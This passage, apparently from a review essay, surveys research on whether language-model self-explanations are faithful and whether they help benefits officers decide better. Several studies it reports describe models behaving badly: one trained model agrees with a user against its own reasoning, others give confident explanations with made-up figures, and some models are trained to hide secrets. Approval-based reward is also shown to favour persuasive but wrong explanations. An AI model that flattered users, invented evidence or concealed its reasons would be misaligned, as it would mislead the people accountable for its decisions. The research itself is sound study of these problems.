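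Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. They took most of the altered questions from real records, which avoids implausible patients and employees. Five other models acted as predictors, and every tested model's explanations helped them, with NSG between 0.11 and 0.37. Average NSG was highest for diabetes (0.43) and lowest for moral dilemmas (0.06).

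About 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a self-driving car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

In the income questions, changing education or occupation made such failures more likely, while changing sex, race or age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, rather than hiding bias. This is only mildly reassuring, because these models had no obvious incentive to hide anything.

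The researchers also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. In all five families, the model's own explanation scored higher, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But little of the score depends on such knowledge. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with an outsider's, so an outsider's account of why someone might give that answer provided almost nine-tenths of the benefit. An officer could therefore get a fairly helpful explanation of a flag from a model that played no part in raising it.

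### When people make the predictions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave a similar task to 28 people. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 0.05, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

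The sample is small and the model is old. Participants had also already thought about the question before making their second prediction, which alone could have raised their confidence. But becoming much more confident and hardly more accurate is bad for someone who has to sign a decision.

The participants' notes suggest that they predicted well when an explanation gave a criterion they could apply to the new question, and badly when it contained a convincing detail that didn't determine the answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant reasonably but wrongly inferred that the model would count police work as dangerous.

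Language models acting as judges gained much more from the explanations than people did, by roughly 15 points for a strong judge and 30 for a weak one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the judges could decline to guess and so may have started from a lower score. On the questions that people answered, the judge's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Explanations trained to help a language model may therefore not help an officer.

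### Learning from experiments on the model

To train a model to explain its decisions truthfully, researchers need example explanations that they know are correct. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) got these examples by experimenting on the model.

In one experiment, the model completed the sentence "Paris is the capital of". The researchers then replaced part of its internal activity with activity recorded while it read the same sentence about Rome, and noted whether the answer changed and to what. In another, they added a hint to a multiple-choice question and recorded what happened when they removed it. They then trained models to predict these results in words. The table shows how often predictions about Qwen3-8B were exactly right.

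| Model giving the explanation | Replaced activity | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training, but Qwen also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did after the same training. The officer could use an explainer like this to find out whether the model would have flagged the household without her colleague's note.

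Training a model to explain itself changes it, so the trained Qwen was explaining the model as it was before training. Li and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a copy. An office would have to do the same, or at least keep the version that made the decisions, because a court will want to know about that version. Li and colleagues also warn that in high-stakes cases, people must check such explanations against more rigorous tests.

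### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts trained models directly for simulatability. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, targets a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In the main version, the original question contains a cue and the altered one doesn't. If a second model can read the reasoning and correctly predict the first model's answer to the altered question, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it can't, the first model rewrites its reasoning, with up to ten attempts. Training then makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

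The method penalises reasoning that gives the wrong impression of whether the model followed a cue, but it doesn't penalise following the cue. In one example, the user describes eating her husband's last doughnut and says she thinks it was no big deal. After training, the model reasons that eating it was inconsiderate, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agrees with her. An officer who had typed her own suspicion into the prompt would benefit from seeing a sentence like that.

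A model could look honest by always saying that the cue changed its answer. To prevent this, Hase and Potts measure how often a monitor catches a cue that changed the answer and how often it correctly clears one that didn't, then multiply the two rates and take the square root. A monitor that catches 50% and clears 98% scores √(0.50 × 0.98) = 0.70. If a model always said that the cue changed its answer, the monitor would clear none and score zero.

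Scores rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions, one of them from professional law exams. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor caught 87% of influential cues, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Asking a model to be faithful, without any training, helped much less.

The gains were small when questions were altered in ways other than planting cues. When a language model wrote the altered questions, for example by changing "most" to "least", accuracy improved by about two points. In two of the four sets, including the law questions, even that improvement came from the model's answers becoming more consistent and easier to predict, not from its reasoning. Training on one kind of altered question didn't carry over to the other.

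Cues that argued against an answer were also difficult. The score for these rose only from 53 to 57, while the score for cues that argued for an answer rose from 34 to 72. A benefits file could contain both kinds, such as one note calling a claim fraudulent and another warning against clearing it. Both notes push the model toward flagging the claim, but a model trained this way might report the influence of only the first.

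*Self-CTRL*, a method by Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), trains a language model's general descriptions of its behaviour instead of its explanations of single answers. The model describes how it handles a type of request, such as requests that invite hate speech, and separately responds to a real request of that type. Other copies of the model judge whether the response fits the description, and a better match earns a higher reward. The researchers can use the reward to change the description, the behaviour or both.

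Changing the descriptions worked well on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Another model used the descriptions to write requests that Llama ought to refuse. Llama refused 36% of these before training and 92% afterwards. On a separate set of requests, NSG rose from −0.09 to 0.81. Changing the behaviour instead cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but the descriptions did not get better at predicting what the model would do.

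For a benefits office, descriptions like these would resemble the outline of the rules that Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people. The office could also write the rule itself and train the model to follow it, so that the way the model decides would be closer to the justification in the letter. This is an extrapolation, since Pres and colleagues tested refusals and biased coin flips, not benefits decisions.

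Rewarding consistency can also lead a model to give vague explanations. With their method, the model often ended up reporting that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. That may have been true, but nobody could use it to predict a refusal. Similarly, the explanation "I flag suspicious claims" would be consistent with every decision a fraud model made. Pres and colleagues dealt with this by asking for specific conditions and by using judges with conflicting ethical views, who tend to disagree about vague rules.

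The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that current measures of faithfulness may partly measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another. Rewarding a model for scoring well on these measures therefore doesn't guarantee that its explanations match its internal computation. The thesis tries to make them match more closely by first identifying which parts of the input influenced the model, then using those parts to guide the written explanation.

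### Explanations that became specific and wrong

Planted cues and tables of patients are simpler and neater than most case files. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) studies behaviour that nobody had planted. Its system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looks for odd behaviour. An investigating model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and runs each version many times to find out what caused the behaviour.

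In one case, a model had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning said the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs. (Papers in a benefits file come in some order too.)

The researchers used thousands of these investigations to train two models in two ways. In the first method, the model saw a proposed edit and answered yes or no to whether the edit would change its behaviour. Both models improved on new investigations, on prompts from a different source, and on planted cues that they hadn't seen in training. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had read only the conversation.

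The second way was closer to what an officer would want. The model learned to explain in its own words why it behaved as it did, by imitating the investigators' reports. These reports list causes and the experiment that supports each one. A report on a coding mistake, for example, states that the model got the answer right about 97% of the time when two variables had neutral names, compared with 13% under the original names.

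The researchers then gave the explanations to five other models, which predicted the effects of edits. Explanations written before training didn't help any of them. Those written after training helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse. The trained models wrote confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, and many were false.

Planted cues reveal more about what the smaller model had learned. The table shows how often each model gave the user's stated opinion as the reason for its answer.

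| Model | When the opinion had changed the answer | When it had made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 61% | 31% |

The smaller model went from almost never reporting the opinion's influence to almost always reporting it, whether or not the influence was real. If researchers had counted only how often the model reported an influence, they would have called this a great success. The larger model learned to tell the cases apart to some extent, but it still reported an influence in almost a third of the cases where the opinion had hardly mattered.

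This is the most important warning in the research so far, because a made-up experiment looks like evidence. Suppose a model trained on such reports tells the officer that it would have cleared the household in 97% of runs if the income report had been on time. The figure sounds like a measurement, but the model may have made it up because such reports contain figures. A vague explanation would at least have prompted her to ask for more.

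In this part of the study, the models imitated reports and received no reward for helping a predictor, so the result doesn't show that rewards for simulatability fail. Karvonen and colleagues also think their tests may understate what the models learned. When an investigation had found a single clear trigger, the models named it more often after training than before. But the same system produced both the training reports and the answers for that test, so the researchers treat the improvement as preliminary.

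The study also casts doubt on the idea that a model is the best source of explanations for its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama on identical data about one of them, and the other model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. Li and colleagues, using a very similar pair, had found that models explained themselves better than another model could. The narrower task may explain the difference, or the advantage may be fragile. If the advantage is small or absent, an office could use a separate model to explain the flags, which would make it easier to replace a bad explainer without changing the model that decides.

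For now, the yes-or-no questions are safer to offer. The officer could ask whether the flag would disappear if the report had been on time, and the office could check the answer by rerunning the claim with that change. But an office that can rerun the claim hardly needs to ask the model. A trained explainer would be more useful for suggesting which of a hundred facts to test.

### Checking explanations against an exact answer

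Some explanations contain statements that a computer can check exactly. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested language models on small worlds such as a slippery grid, a river-crossing puzzle and a reservoir. Model checking works through every possible state of such a world and calculates, for each action, the best achievable chance of reaching the goal.

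Suppose a robot is one square from the exit of an icy grid. If it steps straight toward the exit, it gets there with probability 0.8 and otherwise falls into a hole. If it steps away first, it can take a safer route that reaches the exit with probability 0.9. An explainer that recommends the direct step because the exit is close gives a plausible reason for the wrong action. The checker compares the two probabilities, so nobody has to judge how convincing the reason sounds.

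Gross and Spieker asked models for the best and worst actions, the chance of success, and whether a position was a dead end, and they chose cases that were likely to be hard. Qwen3.5, which reasons before answering, passed 85% of the tests. Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B passed 43%, below the 51% that random answers would pass. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the river-crossing puzzle, which is famous and probably in its training data, but only 59% on a scheduling task.

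These tests cover facts about the world, not the explainer's own reasoning, so a model could name the best action for reasons unrelated to those it gives. Passing is still a minimum requirement, because an explainer that is wrong about which actions are dangerous can't properly explain why a system avoided one.

Software can also check benefit letters against an exact answer, as in the recourse validity tests described earlier, but it cannot calculate whether a sister's transfers are what they appear to be.

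### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can train a second model to read a model's internal activity instead of asking the model about itself. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) recorded the numbers inside a model as it processed text, inserted them into another model, and trained that model to answer ordinary questions about them. The roughly one million training examples included questions about the first model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about the text, and predictions of the words just before or after the recorded passage.

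The researchers tried these "oracles" on models that other people had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a word without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal activity. On three of four tasks of this general kind, oracles did at least as well as the best existing method, including those that don't read internal activity.

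An oracle can also get an answer right without revealing anything about how the model works. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the numbers and answer from that. If the officer asked an oracle about our household and the oracle mentioned bank deposits, it might only be repeating the file.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* tested oracles and two other tools for reading a model's internal activity, using natural behaviour as the test case. None of the tools helped a predictor work out which edits would change what the model did, and this held across three families of predictor. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where it existed.

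In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", a famous streamer's name that was also the default setting of an unrelated function elsewhere in the prompt. When the researchers changed that default, Gemma stopped using "xqc". The predictor had wrongly attributed the choice to fame because the tool's output was full of famous streamers.

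A secret trained into a model stands out because it appears in the model's activity but not in the text. The cause of an ordinary decision, however, is usually already in the file. These tools might therefore help most when a model has inferred something the file doesn't state, such as a claimant's nationality from her name, but this is a guess that none of these studies tested.

Developers already use interpretability tools on questions whose answers nobody can check. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, the reports released with those models, describe using them to investigate, for example, whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. According to *Would This Change Your Answer?*, most of these examples come with caveats about how far to trust the tools. An officer shouldn't rely on such tools as her main evidence at a hearing.

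### What if the reward came from the person who signs?

None of these methods trained explanations for someone who has to defend a decision, so what follows is inference.

Rewarding explanations for how well they predict the model is a good start, but an explanation can score well without helping the officer notice missing evidence. For example, "I flag claims with large unexplained deposits, two house moves and a late report" might predict the model perfectly and earn the full reward without prompting anyone to ask where the £600 came from. A reward designed for the officer could give extra credit for naming missing evidence that would change the result. Researchers could test whether the care-home invoices would change it by adding them to the file and running the model again.

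They could also choose altered claims that would matter at a hearing. Mayne and colleagues used whichever similar records were available, but an officer most needs to know about changes that would expose a bad reason, such as a different postcode, a different nationality or the removal of a colleague's note. Each kind of change would need its own minimum score, because a model that described its use of deposits accurately could do well on average even if it described its use of postcodes badly.

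Asking officers which explanations they prefer would be much cheaper, and much riskier. Suppose the model flags 100 claims, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and the officer either accepts or rejects each flag after reading an explanation. These numbers are invented:

| | Plain explanations | Persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags she accepts | 72 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong flags she accepts | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
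| Score if the reward is her approval | 77 | 98 |
| Score if the reward is a correct decision | 87 | 82 |

Training for approval would favour persuasive explanations, even though they make the accountable person's decisions worse. This can happen without anyone intending it. If some of the model's explanations are more convincing than others, the reward makes those more common, whether or not they are true. A confident tone or an invented percentage would make an explanation more likely to be rewarded. Hong and Roth's participants became more confident without becoming much more accurate, and the researchers don't describe any training for approval behind the explanations those participants saw.

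Rewarding correct decisions is better, but the office has to know which decisions were correct, and it mostly learns of mistakes when someone appeals. If a persuasive letter discourages an honest household from appealing a wrong decision, the office will record that decision as correct, and training on those records would reward the model for writing such letters. To avoid this, the office would need investigators to thoroughly check a random sample of claims, including those nobody had challenged.

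Test results also depend on who reads the explanations. In the August study, the same explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, so a developer who tested them only on a weak predictor would have seen an improvement. An officer may understand benefit rules well but know little about how models work. It would be sensible to test explanations on several kinds of reader and reject those that make any kind worse at predicting.

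If two language models train together for long enough, the explanations could also come to contain signals that the predictor can use but people can't see, like Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary software that highlighted punctuation when it was wrong. Paraphrasing each explanation before the predictor reads it might remove some of these signals. Officers' ratings could still help decide whether an explanation is readable, as long as a separate test that their opinions can't influence decides whether it is true.

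## Do explanations help accountable people decide better?

Even a truthful explanation may not improve an officer's decisions. Asking her whether it helped is a poor way to find out, because she rarely learns whether she was right.

### What to measure instead of trust

Explanations are better judged by whether people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong than by how much people trust it. More trust is good only if the model deserves it. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), 302 online participants judged whether reviews were genuine, saw an AI's advice, and could then change their answers. The researchers measured how often people corrected a wrong answer after good advice and how often they kept a right answer after bad advice.

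Suppose an officer starts out wrong on 20 claims that the model gets right, and corrects 15 of them, for a score of 75%. She starts out right on 10 claims that the model gets wrong, and keeps her answer on 4, for a score of 40%. She corrects most of her mistakes when the model is right, but she also abandons most of her correct answers when it is wrong.

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI start with the same mistake, as could easily happen with our household's £600. A test should also measure recovery, the share of all the AI's errors where the person ends up making the right decision. It should weigh final decisions by their consequences, since wrongly stopping someone's rent money does more harm than missing a small overpayment.

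### How much could an explanation add?

An explanation can fail because people misuse it or because it adds nothing to what they already have. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) separate these causes by imagining a reader who makes the best possible use of any information. If this reader already has the whole case file, an explanation adds nothing, because software calculated it from the file and the model's output. Explanations can help only people who don't fully use everything in the file on their own.

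Guo and colleagues therefore compare the most that anyone could gain from the file, the part of that gain that people's own decisions miss, and the improvement that the explanation actually brings. With invented figures for the benefits office:

| Quantity | Share of correct decisions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Most the file could add | 60% by stopping every flagged payment, 85% with ideal use of the file | 25 points |
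| Most it could add to officers' own decisions | 78% without the explanation, 85% with ideal use of the file | 7 points |
| What the explanation did add | 78% without it, 80% with it | 2 points |

The explanation raised officers' accuracy by two percentage points out of a possible seven. If officers had already been right 84% of the time, even an excellent explanation could have added only one point, so a disappointing result would have been weak evidence that the explanation was poor.

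The ideal reader would still decide our household's case wrongly, because the file doesn't mention the sister. The framework can allow for this if asking for the invoices is one of the available decisions. Guo and colleagues' medical example similarly concerns whether to order a biopsy. A test that let officers choose only between stopping and continuing the payments would miss the most useful effect an explanation could have, which is to prompt them to ask for the invoices.

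Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of what an ideal reader could learn from the text. Highlighting the words that LIME picked out raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing two similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the explanations' content, such as closer reading. By the researchers' approximate figures, accuracy could have risen by about 40 points, so the best explanation achieved only a quarter of the possible gain.

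In the other study, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. People's own judgments already contained nearly all the useful information in the explanations, and Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure. A benefits office could check for this cheaply before buying explanations by having officers decide some closed cases without them. The finding also helps explain a meta-analysis they cite, in which explanations brought no significant improvement on average. Such an average can combine tasks where explanations could add useful information with tasks where they couldn't.

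### Does a more faithful explanation help more?

Developers often choose between explanation methods by scoring their faithfulness, assuming that more faithful explanations help people understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this assumption with 200 graduates. Participants saw jagged lines, each with a peak or a valley hidden among random movements of similar size. A simulated AI put lines with a peak in class A and lines with a valley in class B. A heat map was meant to show which part of the line the AI had used. It covered exactly the right part for one group, and the researchers shifted it partly off target for the others. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more lines, where guessing would get half right.

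| Heat map's overlap with the right part | Correct predictions | Participants who could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference in people's performance between explanations that were 100% and 85% faithful could be due to chance. People did clearly worse at 70%, but dropping to 55% made little further difference. A developer could therefore raise an explanation's faithfulness from 55% to 70%, which is real technical progress, without helping people decide better.

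Participants also varied widely, which the averages don't show. With a perfect heat map, 23 of the 51 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the others scored close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. The other 11 may have learned to use the map without being able to state the rule, which would put them at a disadvantage at a hearing.

People who had received a misleading explanation often didn't realise it, and their ratings did little to reveal the problem. In the two groups with the worst heat maps, 40% and 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although nobody in either group got more than 15 answers right. With perfect maps, 59% agreed.

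The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the bad maps were worse than no maps. The simulated AI was also always right, so a faithful map pointed to the correct answer. An officer most needs a faithful explanation when the model is wrong, and it should then reveal a bad reason or a missing fact. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the AI's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness separately, which would show whether people notice these flaws.

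### Why the task matters

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which explanations written by language models helped with one kind of problem but not another. The first used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty-seven participants, paid according to how many they solved, answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was about the same, 48.8%, with the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

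A second experiment, with 100 people, compared different kinds of help on similar puzzles. The AI was right 60% of the time. Every kind of help beat working alone, but none was significantly better than the AI's answer by itself.

The third experiment used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people took part, 20 in each group, and the AI was again right 60% of the time.

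| Help on the LSAT questions | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This is one of the best experimental results for explanations. Only the people given the language model's explanations did better than if they had always copied the AI, and they improved in both columns, so they weren't just trusting it more. They still missed over half of the AI's errors. The groups were also small, and the experts' explanations came from an earlier study, so the result doesn't establish that language models explain better than experts.

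Results probably differ between the tasks because LSAT questions are written arguments, so a reader can check an explanation against the question line by line. A description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the pattern. A benefits file looks more like the LSAT, since it consists of rules and documents. But our household's file, unlike an LSAT question, doesn't contain everything needed to reach an answer.

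### Fraud analysts with real costs

Most of the people in these experiments had no experience of the work. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested three professional fraud analysts, who decided whether to approve real online purchases. With the model's score, they were faster but much less accurate than with the purchase data alone. Adding explanations restored much of the lost accuracy.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They reduced the share of fraudulent purchases from half to 15%, to match the analysts' ordinary work, and now let analysts pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague. They also added explanations made from random features, and others made from irrelevant ones such as the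 last two digits of an internet address.

They also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong decisions. They estimated that blocking a legitimate $100 order cost about $80 in current and future sales, while letting a fraudulent one through cost $300. Wrongly blocking three such orders would therefore cost the retailer less than missing a single fraud.

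| What the analysts saw | Average time | Correct decisions | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51 | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 67 | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 66 | 80.9% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58 | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random explanation | 56 | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant explanation | 62 | 81.2% | 9.7% |

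The score made analysts faster. The real explanations, taken together, slowed them down again without significantly changing accuracy or revenue, and did no better than the nonsense ones. But analysts felt surer with the real explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. LIME also had the highest losses in the table, though that difference could be chance. Analysts could tell that the nonsense explanations were bad and rated them poorly, but made much the same decisions with them.

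The reversal is a strong argument for realistic tests, though the researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. The study also had only three analysts, who all worked through the stages in the same order. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that by the end the analysts had learned to ignore explanations. In interviews, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted facts compared with past decisions. None had to defend a decision to a customer whose order they had blocked.

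### Does being answerable change how people use AI?

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers) describes findings of each kind. Accountability has made people's probability estimates more accurate and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. It has also made people defensive, more willing to spend money on failing projects and more easily distracted by weak evidence.

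In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps when people expect to answer to someone they respect whose views they don't know, and when they don't feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

An officer's situation often doesn't meet these conditions. If she knows that her manager likes to see flags upheld, the easiest thing to do is uphold them. If she doesn't think about her reasons until the household appeals, she will be defending a letter she has already signed. Telling her before she opens the file that someone will question her, but not what that person thinks, would come closer to what Tetlock recommends.

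Research on automation began with simpler aids than today's AI. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map in a simulated flight. Half had an automated aid that announced events. It failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these instructions an average of 3.92 times, even though they knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid wasn't.

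Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then used a flight simulation to test whether accountability reduces such errors. According to Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) in *Check the box!*, people who were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students doing a simulated combat task. Only students who had not been made accountable made more mistakes when the aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time.

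Professionals responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making airline pilots accountable in a simulator made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. That could mean a real sense of responsibility makes pilots more careful even though an experimenter's instructions don't, or just that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible. A benefits officer may resemble the pilots more than the students, because her job already makes her answerable.

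Recent studies with AI advice give little support for simply reminding people that they are responsible. Kupfer and colleagues asked participants to choose job applicants using an AI dashboard. Participants checked the recommendations more thoroughly when told that the system could make errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments on a simulated medical task and also found that warnings made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Saying that the AI was wrong 20% of the time worked better than saying it was right 80% of the time. Even so, people who had both the AI and a warning made more mistakes than people who worked without AI.

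Being told that you are responsible is a much weaker form of accountability than expecting to have to explain your decision. Being told you are responsible also differs from being under pressure to do well, which sometimes improved and sometimes worsened people's use of advice in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered trial that began in October 2025, varies how accountable people are for an AI's errors in forecasting product demand. The trial runs until December 2027, and its registry entry gives no results.

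None of the nine studies of explanations described so far in this discussion of reliance made participants justify their decisions to someone who could challenge them. The nine are the two that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, the one by Baer and colleagues, three by Cohen and colleagues, the two with fraud analysts, and the one on performance pressure. The Dutch police experiment came closer, since participants expected an intelligence chief to review their choices, but all of them were told this, so the effect of expecting a review can't be isolated. The experiments that did vary accountability used cockpit alerts and similar aids, not explanations of an AI's output.

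### A test with someone to answer to

The missing experiment would vary explanations and accountability together. For a benefits office, it could work like this:

1. **Recruit officers who do this work.** *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* used 150 lay people to judge defendants' guilt, while acknowledging that justice officials would have been more realistic. The researchers should decide at random which officers will face questioning, and tell them before they see any claims. An officer who expects questions about some claims may be more careful with all of them, so the comparison has to be between officers, and three won't be enough.
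2. **Plant errors in closed claims.** Investigators must already have established the truth about each claim, including claims that nobody appealed. Some flags should rest on a wrong date, a missing fact or a bad reason such as a postcode, with evidence of the mistake in the file or available on request. The share of wrong flags should match the office's usual rate, because people may behave differently if half the flags are wrong.
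3. **Vary the explanation.** For each claim, officers see the score alone, the score with a real explanation, or the score with an irrelevant one. They can stop the payments, continue them or ask for a document.
4. **Require written reasons.** Officers in the questioning group explain each decision before anyone tells them the true outcome.
5. **Bring in an opponent.** A trained advocate argues against whichever decision the officer made. If the advocate always spoke for the household, officers could avoid trouble by letting every claim through. They may change their decisions afterwards.
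6. **Score the final decisions against the truth.** A well-written defence of a wrong decision earns nothing.

Researchers who want to know how advice changes minds could also record the officer's provisional decision before the officer sees the score. The advocate shouldn't see that decision, because people tend to stick to an earlier opinion when they have to defend it in front of someone.

Suppose four groups of officers each decide the same 100 flagged claims, 80 of which involve undeclared income. The researchers give 7 penalty points for a wrongly stopped payment and 3 for a missed case, the ratio implied by the office's threshold of 0.70. Each document request adds half a point for the delay. The example leaves out the irrelevant explanations for brevity, and all the results are invented.

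| | No questioning, score only | No questioning, with explanation | Questioning, score only | Questioning, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right flags upheld (of 80) | 72 | 76 | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong flags rejected (of 20) | 6 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 81 | 77 | 85 |
| Documents requested | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Total cost | 127 | 122 | 128 | 88 |

In the last column, officers missed 8 cases, wrongly stopped 7 payments and asked for 30 documents, so the cost is 8 × 3 + 7 × 7 + 30 × 0.5 = 88.

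When nobody questions the officers, the explanation raises accuracy by three points and lowers the total cost by 5 points, but only because officers agree with the model more often. They catch one fewer of its errors. Questioning alone makes officers doubt good flags as well as bad ones, and the total cost hardly changes. When officers are questioned, the explanation lowers the cost by 40 points. Testing explanations only on people who answer to nobody would have missed almost all of this reduction.

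The framework of Guo and colleagues can be used to compare the 40-point gain with the largest gain possible. Upholding every flag would lose 20 × 7 = 140 points, and officers who faced questioning with only the score lost 128. If ideal use of the files and available documents would lose 20, those officers could have gained at most 108 points. The explanation gained them 40 of those, or 37%.

Real results could easily go the other way, because an explanation also gives officers a ready-made defence. To find out, researchers should compare decisions before and after the questioning. Suppose officers who saw only the score upheld 15 wrong flags at first and withdrew 4 under questioning, while officers who saw the explanation upheld 8 and withdrew 1. The explanation would have prevented some mistakes, but officers would have corrected a smaller share of the rest. Those may have been the most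 difficult claims, or officers may have been repeating the explanation to the advocate. The written reasons and a transcript of the questioning would help researchers tell which.
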